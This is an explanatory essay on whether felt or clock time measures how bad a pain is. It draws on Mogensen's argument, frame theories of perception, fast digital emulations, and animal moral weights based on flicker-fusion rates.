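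Recent studies haven't settled the matter. *Subliminal visual stimulation produces behavioural oscillations in multiple frequencies* (2025) reports that people's performance on a visual timing task rises and falls rhythmically, but its data are consistent with both separate frames and a continuous process that works better at some moments than at others. Singhal and Srinivasan (2025), in *Deciphering temporal scales of visual awareness*, argue that awareness changes on several timescales at once, in which case there may be no single number of frames to count.

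Many researchers have looked for the frame rate in the alpha rhythm, a brain wave of roughly ten cycles per second. One experiment found that speeding up this rhythm with weak electrical currents made people judge that a stimulus lasted longer, as we might expect from the quantum theory, but a very similar experiment found no such effect. *No Evidence That Resting‐State Individual Alpha Frequency Represents a Mechanism* (2025) found no link between a person's alpha rhythm and several illusions about moving objects that frames were supposed to explain.

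In *Individual alpha frequency predicts the sensitivity of time perception*, Morrow, Wilson and colleagues (2026) showed 55 people a dot for up to about a second and asked them to estimate how long it lasted. People with faster alpha rhythms gave more consistent estimates, but not longer ones. This counts somewhat against the idea that more frames make things seem longer. It isn't a strong test, because participants had practised with feedback about the true durations and could have learned to correct for their own pace. They also reported judged duration, and were looking at dots rather than feeling pain.

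### Why not simply count the frames?

Suppose that experience comes in frames and that the number of frames determines felt duration. A defender of the felt-time view might think that nothing more needs explaining, because if a frame of pain is the smallest unit of pain, more frames mean more pain.

Mogensen objects that not every possible mind has frames. Even if human experience is discrete, nothing about consciousness seems to require this, and a mind with continuous experience could presumably be in pain. One could say that there is no number of discrete experiences such a mind has in a minute, but then counting can't tell us how bad the minute is. One could say that it has infinitely many, one for each instant, but a second contains just as many instants as an hour. Or one could say that it has a single experience for as long as it stays conscious, but then eight hours of pain between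 two periods of unconsciousness would be no worse than one second. Since none of these answers is acceptable, counting frames can't be the basic way to measure pain, and we need some other reason to think that their number matters.

One could avoid this problem by counting frames in discrete minds and measuring pain some other way in continuous ones. But then we would have no obvious way to compare pain between the two, and no explanation of why the right measure differs.

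In the comments on the forum summary, a reader asked about the opposite case, where frames of pain have no duration and are separated by gaps. However many frames there are, their durations add up to zero, so measuring pain by clock time would imply that the mind has none, which is absurd. Counting the frames would give a sensible result, since twice as many frames would mean twice as much pain. The reader suggested that we prefer to measure durations only because we assume consciousness is continuous.

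Mogensen found the objection interesting and said he would need to think about it more. His first reaction was that things of zero size cause trouble elsewhere too. If a dart lands at a random point on a board, each exact point has zero probability, but the dart has to land somewhere, and such cases can make otherwise plausible principles of choice conflict. It isn't clear that any mind could have frames of zero duration, since even a nerve cell takes time to fire. If one could, it would be a problem for the clock-time view, which Mogensen doesn't argue for. It would give us a reason to count frames in that special case, but wouldn't show that counting is right when frames take up time.

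### Two reasons why more frames might be worse

Mogensen himself offers two possible explanations of why the number of frames could matter. Both depend on guesses about how the mind works.

The first is that shorter frames preserve brief peaks of pain that longer frames would smooth out. This would make a difference if pain gets disproportionately worse as it becomes more intense, as some philosophers believe. Suppose that badness is the square of intensity, and that a pain has intensity 8 for one short interval and 2 for the next. A mind with short frames feels both, and the total badness is

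8² + 2² = 68.

A mind with frames twice as long might feel only the average, which is 5 throughout. Over the same two intervals, the badness would be

5² + 5² = 50.

This explanation relies on a guess that longer frames average the intensity. If they preserved the peak instead, the second mind would feel 8 throughout, and its pain would have a badness of 128, worse than the first mind's. Even if the guess is right, the explanation doesn't apply to steady pain. A steady pain of intensity 5 has a badness of 50 in both minds, however many frames it takes up. So the explanation gives no general reason to think that more frames make a pain worse.

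The other possibility is that pain comes in short bursts, separated by periods of unconsciousness too brief to notice. If time feels slower when the bursts come more often, and each burst stays the same length, then pain fills more of each second when time feels slower. Suppose each burst lasts 30 milliseconds and each gap lasts 70. One second then contains ten bursts, or 300 milliseconds of pain. If the bursts come twice as often, it contains 600 milliseconds of pain, which is surely worse.

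Mogensen doesn't think we can rule out gaps in our experience by introspection. An experience of something continuous may not itself be continuous, just as an experience of something red isn't itself red. In each burst, the pain could seem to have lasted through the moments just before, including the gap. Still, the evidence for frames doesn't show that there are gaps, because consciousness could work like a flat screen, which holds each image until the next replaces it. We also have no particular reason to think that the bursts would stay the same length. If they became half as long when they came twice as often, they would still fill only 300 milliseconds. In *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience*, Mogensen calls the whole idea extremely speculative.

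Even if it is true, there is a limit to how much worse the pain can get. With bursts of x milliseconds and gaps of y milliseconds, pain normally fills x out of every x + y milliseconds. At most it could fill all of them, which would make the pain worse by a factor of

(x + y)/x = 1 + y/x.

In the example, this is about 3.3. At that point there are no gaps left, and more bursts would fit only if each were shorter. A very fast digital mind's pain could be a million times worse per second in this way only if bursts of experience filled just a millionth of ordinary waking life.

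More importantly, this explanation doesn't support the felt-time view. If it is correct, the pain is worse because it fills more clock time, and our only mistake was to assume that it filled the whole period from start to finish. Felt duration might then be a better guide to the length of a pain than a stopwatch, but it would matter only as a sign of how much clock time the pain takes up. So the most general reason Mogensen can find for caring about frames doesn't make felt duration important in itself. This isn't an argument for the clock-time view, though, since we have no good evidence that pain comes in bursts.

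### Could another theory do better?

Mogensen gives no argument that every theory of felt duration will have these problems. Simon Prosser offers an alternative theory, which explains felt duration in terms of the actions we perceive as possible within a given time. On this theory, a second would feel longer to a creature that could do more in it. Mogensen thinks his criticism of the cognitivist theory also applies to Prosser's. Presumably, being able to do more during a pain doesn't in itself make the pain worse.

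Lee rejects theories on which time feels slower when more information passes through experience. We distinguish events in time much more finely by hearing than by sight, but time doesn't seem to pass more slowly in what we hear. Closing our eyes removes a huge amount of information, but doesn't make time seem to speed up. Lee thinks a flow of information, or of thoughts, can affect how long something feels only if the mind uses it to keep track of time. The flow would then be a cause of the feeling and not the feeling itself. If this is right, the cognitivist theory is mistaken, and we learn less about felt duration from Mogensen's objection to it.

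Lee thinks a long experience has a felt duration only in the sense that it seems, in retrospect, to have lasted a certain time. This doesn't help the felt-time view much. As Lee admits, a painful hour is hardly more attractive if someone promises to make it seem short afterwards. That impression could also change from moment to moment, and a person too disoriented by pain might not have one at all.

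Defenders of felt time might do better to say that felt duration is a basic feature of experience that we can't explain in terms of anything else. Then we couldn't make it look unimportant by describing it in plainer terms. Lee argues against this view partly by citing illusions. If a single felt time ran through all of experience, stretching it for a sound should stretch it for everything else. But when an unexpected sound seems to last longer than it does, a light flickering at the same time doesn't seem to flicker more slowly. One could reply that each sense has its own felt time, but then it would be unclear how many kinds there are and which one measures a pain.

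A basic felt duration also wouldn't explain why a pain that feels longer is worse, as Mogensen wants a theory to do. Defenders could answer that nobody can really explain why a more intense pain is worse either. Mogensen would presumably reply that we understand intensity much better. The bioethics thesis that defends felt time instead favors the cognitivist theory over the frame theory, and disputes Mogensen's claim that the speed of thought is a poor basis for measuring welfare. Mogensen presents his argument as a challenge, not a proof, and thinks the burden is now on those who believe felt duration matters to say what it is and why we should care about it.

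## What each view implies for fast and slow minds

The importance of answering that challenge depends partly on how much minds can differ in speed. For digital minds, the gap could be enormous. Mogensen takes his figures from Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future society of brain emulations. Electronic circuits can send signals millions of times faster than nerve cells, and can change their internal state billions of times faster than nerve cells react. An emulation might need many electronic steps to reproduce what a single nerve cell does, so it would run at a lower multiple than these component speeds suggest. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, still think it likely that humanlike digital minds could think thousands of times faster than we do, and perhaps millions.

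The differences among animals are much smaller. An assassin fly needs 6 to 9 milliseconds to process an image and prepare to act on it, whereas human photoreceptors take 30 to 60 milliseconds just to start signalling the brain. Animals also differ in their critical flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a flickering light begins to look steady. For humans, it is around 60 flashes per second (60 Hz). Pied flycatchers, which are small songbirds, reach 146 Hz at most and averaged about 138 Hz in the original study. Honeybees, dragonflies and flies reach 200 to 350 Hz, while leatherback turtles reach only 15 Hz.

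A flycatcher can see gaps in a light that looks steady to us. This shows how finely its vision separates events in time, but not how much time the bird feels pass. On the cognitivist theory, felt time depends on the speed of thought, so sharper vision is almost no evidence about it. On the quantum theory, sharper vision could be a sign of shorter frames, and so of more frames per second.

Even then, the flicker rate can't simply be the frame rate. At 60 Hz, a flash comes about every 17 milliseconds, but the experiment with spreading lines suggested that human frames last between 290 and 450 milliseconds. If that is right, a single frame contains about 20 flashes, and people still notice the flicker. A bird could therefore see finer detail within each frame without having more frames than we do.

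### One pain at three speeds

Suppose an emulation's life contains a pain that feels an hour long, and we can run this life at different speeds. The table shows how bad the pain is on each view, with its badness at human speed set to 1.

| Speed of the emulation | Clock time of the pain | Badness on the felt-time view | Badness on the clock-time view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 1 hour | 1 | 1 |
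| 1,000 times human speed | 3.6 seconds | 1 | 0.001 |
| One tenth of human speed | 10 hours | 1 | 10 |

This example is not Mogensen's, and he doesn't assert the clock-time view. His thesis is about pains that take equal clock time, but these three have equal felt duration, so it doesn't imply a ranking of them. It does apply if we compare one clock hour of the fast emulation's pain, which would feel like a thousand hours, with one clock hour of equally intense human pain. Mogensen denies that we have a good reason to think the emulation's hour is worse.

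The two views also have different implications for how to use a computer. According to Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite on this point, running a mind twice as fast takes close to twice as much hardware, up to speeds well beyond the human one. Someone with a large computer might therefore have to choose between running one mind at 1,000 times human speed and 1,000 minds at human speed. Either way, an hour of computing produces 1,000 hours of felt experience, so on the felt-time view the two options are equally good if the experiences are. Measured by the clock, however, the thousand minds have 1,000 hours of experience between them, compared with one hour for the single mind. On the clock-time view, running the thousand minds is therefore much better if their lives are pleasant and much worse if they are painful.

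We could go further and use the same computer to run a million minds at a thousandth of human speed, ignoring the extra memory this would need. Each mind would feel only 3.6 seconds go by in an hour. But together they would have a million hours of experience by the clock, so on the clock-time view their pleasures would be a thousand times more valuable again. The view seems to imply that we should run happy minds as slowly as possible, which many people will find absurd. This is a problem for anyone who holds the clock-time view, but not for Mogensen, who only doubts the felt-time view.

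### Idle hardware and paused minds

The clock-time view has this implication only if a slower mind's experiences take up more clock time. In the comments on *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a reader pointed out that changing a processor's clock speed changes only how long it waits before the next step, not how fast signals travel through it. The reader thought this delay matters no more morally than the length of a period of unconsciousness.

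Suppose that signals take 0.2 nanoseconds to pass through the processor at each step. At a billion steps per second, each step lasts one nanosecond, and the processor is idle for 0.8 nanoseconds. At half that speed, each step lasts two nanoseconds, and the processor is idle for 1.8 nanoseconds. If the mind has experiences only during the 0.2 nanoseconds when signals are moving, both runs contain the same amount of experience by the clock. The two runs would then also be equally good on the clock-time view, and the same could be true of Simone's copies if they differed only in this way.

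In an endnote to the *Noûs* version, Mogensen allows that if experience comes in brief bursts with gaps between them, someone might deny that the copies' experiences take up different amounts of clock time. But changes in idle time can account for only a limited change in speed, just as gaps in consciousness limit how much worse a pain can get when time slows down. The processor in the example has no idle time at five billion steps per second. To make it faster, engineers would need hardware in which the signals themselves take less time, and the experience would then take less clock time too. Most of the huge speed difference between electronic circuits and nerve cells comes from this difference in signal time. The objection may therefore work for different settings of one chip, but it doesn't show that a fast emulation has as much experience by the clock as the human it came from.

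It is also unclear whether experience stops when the processor is idle. A processor keeps its state between steps, and perhaps an experience can persist in the same way. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, raise a more extreme case, in which someone pauses a computation for 1,000 years in the middle of an experience. Does the experience last all that time, or does the subject feel nothing?

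Suppose the computation underlying a mind pauses for a thousand years in the middle of a toothache. If the experience continues during the pause, the clock-time view implies that the toothache lasts a thousand years, even though the mind would notice nothing unusual when the computation resumed. If the mind feels nothing during the pause, the pause is harmless. On the felt-time view, the pause can be harmless in either case, as long as it adds no felt time. This puzzle is hard to dismiss as one about broken computers, because even a working computer pauses very briefly between steps. Campero and colleagues also imagine a computer that takes one step every thousand years, and ask whether its experiences would come and go.

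One response is that a computation is partly defined by its timing. Campero and colleagues mention a proposal by the philosophers Ritchie and Klein that a real-time computation must go through the right steps at the right speed. On this proposal, a computer that stopped for a thousand years would not have carried out the computation, so we couldn't assume that it produced the same experience. Campero and colleagues think this would refine the idea that consciousness depends on computation without ruling out conscious computers.

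How much the proposal helps depends on how we define the right speed. If we speed up an emulation together with its virtual surroundings, the relative timing of everything in its world stays the same. The fast emulation can then have the same experiences as the original if only relative timing matters. But if the timing has to be right by an outside clock, the emulation may have different experiences or none, and the three rows of the table don't describe the same pain.

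A forum reader tried to avoid the problem by supposing that time comes in indivisible units, with one state of the mind in each. Two minds with the same experiences would then always take the same amount of clock time. Mogensen replied that the smallest units of physical time needn't line up with frames of experience or steps of a computation. A slower processor could still spread the same computation over more of those units.

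How a computer divides its work also matters on the clock-time view. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, notes that the clusters of chips that run today's language models often interweave the computations for many different chats. Suppose our thousand minds at human speed share one very fast processor in this way, each using it for a thousandth of the time. In an hour, each mind is active for 3.6 seconds, so their active time adds up to one hour. The clock-time view then gives a reason to prefer the thousand minds to the single fast one only if their experiences continue while they wait their turn. If the minds instead run side by side, the reason to prefer them remains.

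Shiller argues that we could coherently say either that such a cluster contains many minds or that it contains at most one, and sees no clear way to decide. If there is at most one, the comparison fails on both views. But the clock-time view has another problem, because the amount of welfare in a computer could depend on a scheduling decision that none of the minds in it could detect.

### How much digital minds could count for

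Shulman and Bostrom use speed to argue that digital minds could be "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more welfare than humans do from the same resources. Citing Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle, they say that if a digital mind experiences thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, subjective time seems to be the right measure of what it gains from living longer.

Speed is one of nine routes that Shulman and Bostrom list, and the other eight don't require felt duration to matter. People could copy digital minds quickly and in vast numbers, and might be able to keep them alive much more cheaply than humans. Designers could give them pleasant experiences more of the time, or pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce. Digital minds might also have desires that are very strong or very easy to satisfy, achieve more than humans can, or be much larger than human minds.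 Some of these possibilities matter only on particular theories of welfare. A hedonist, for example, wouldn't count satisfying a very strong desire as a benefit in itself.

The argument from digital minds' low energy needs partly depends on how we measure time. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year. If that is a calendar year, the comparison is compatible with the clock-time view. But if a digital year takes little energy only because the computer runs it in an afternoon, it would count as an afternoon on the clock-time view.

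Speed also matters more on some views of population ethics than on others. Copying a mind creates new individuals, whereas running a mind faster gives more felt time to one that already exists. If felt time doesn't count, the case for enormous digital welfare therefore weakens more for people who think morality is mainly about benefiting existing individuals, not creating more happy ones. They could still accept that existing digital minds might enjoy more intense pleasures or need fewer resources to live.

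In the forum summary, Mogensen says his argument could significantly reduce our estimate of how much digital minds will contribute to total future welfare. That seems right if people run a fixed number of minds very fast. But if people used the same hardware to run more minds at lower speeds, the total might not fall at all, even on the clock-time view.

More recent forecasts also treat speed as one possible source of very large welfare. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds, AI, forecasting, philosophy and related fields for *Futures with Digital Minds*. They asked the experts to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median expert thought digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of the first one's creation.

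Few of the experts expected digital welfare to come mainly from individuals with enormous capacities for it. Their median estimate was that minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity would account for 7.5% of all digital welfare ten years after the first digital mind, and the most common answer was zero. Their reasons for doubt included technical difficulty and a lack of commercial demand for such minds, so these answers aren't evidence that they accept the clock-time view. But the comments did include the point that if welfare depends on clock time, faster experience won't increase a digital mind's capacity for it. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably included too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

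### Flycatchers, turtles and moral weights

Mogensen puts the chance of morally relevant differences in felt time among animals at between 10% and 30%, well below Schukraft's 70%, though he says this view is neither very stable nor especially well considered. He is more sceptical than Schukraft that differences in felt time matter morally, but no more sceptical that they exist. He would therefore give less weight than before to small, fast animals such as the pied flycatcher, and more to large, slow ones such as the leatherback turtle.

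A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that if felt time matters, a minute of pain counts in proportion to an animal's flicker-fusion frequency, and that otherwise it counts the same for every animal. If a human minute counts as 1 either way, and p is our credence that felt time matters, then the expected weight of a minute for an animal with frequency f is

p × f/60 + (1 − p).

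At Schukraft's 70%, the formula gives weights of about 2.0 for the flycatcher and 0.48 for the turtle, so the bird's minute counts about four times as much. At 20%, the middle of Mogensen's range, the weights are about 1.3 and 0.85, and it counts about one and a half times as much. Neither Schukraft nor Mogensen endorses this calculation. Schukraft's 70% covers any morally relevant difference in felt time, including differences that aren't proportional to flicker fusion, and the formula assumes that the animals' pains are otherwise equally bad.

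When Mogensen wrote the summary in January 2024, Rethink Priorities was using flicker-fusion frequencies to inform its moral weights, partly because of Schukraft's research. Anyone who does this must not count speed twice. If we already measure the length of a flycatcher's pain in felt time, we shouldn't also multiply the result by a higher moral weight because the bird feels more time. Mogensen's argument is a reason to give such adjustments less weight, but a credence of 10% to 30% isn't low enough to justify ignoring them.

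Mogensen leaves open whether fast animals tend to feel pain more intensely. If they do, a flycatcher's pain could be worse than a turtle's even on the clock-time view. A fast emulation's pain, by contrast, feels exactly like the original. If a pain is only as intense as it feels, as Mogensen suspects, the emulation's pain is equally intense at every speed.

The bioethics thesis that defends felt time proposes a different way to add up welfare. It starts from how we measure other things that happen in a brain. If a brain processes a certain amount of a hormone and we run everything in it twice as fast, it processes the same amount in half the time. We wouldn't say that it had processed only half as much hormone. The author thinks we should measure the amount of experience in a similar way, and so replaces the usual sum of welfare over clock time with

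∫ E(t) T′(t) dt.

Here E(t) is how good or bad the experience is at clock time t, and T′(t) is how fast the subject's stream of thought runs. For the emulation at 1,000 times human speed, T′ is 1,000, so 3.6 seconds of pain count as much as an hour at human speed.

The formula gives the felt-time view's answer because it multiplies by the speed of thought, so it can't by itself justify multiplying by that speed. It is easy to apply to copies of a single mind whose thoughts differ only in speed. To compare a flycatcher with a turtle, we would need a common unit of thought, which the cognitivist theory doesn't provide. Mogensen still expects that if felt time matters, we may need to care a bit more about flies and less about turtles. Flicker-fusion frequencies would support this only if animals with faster vision also think faster.
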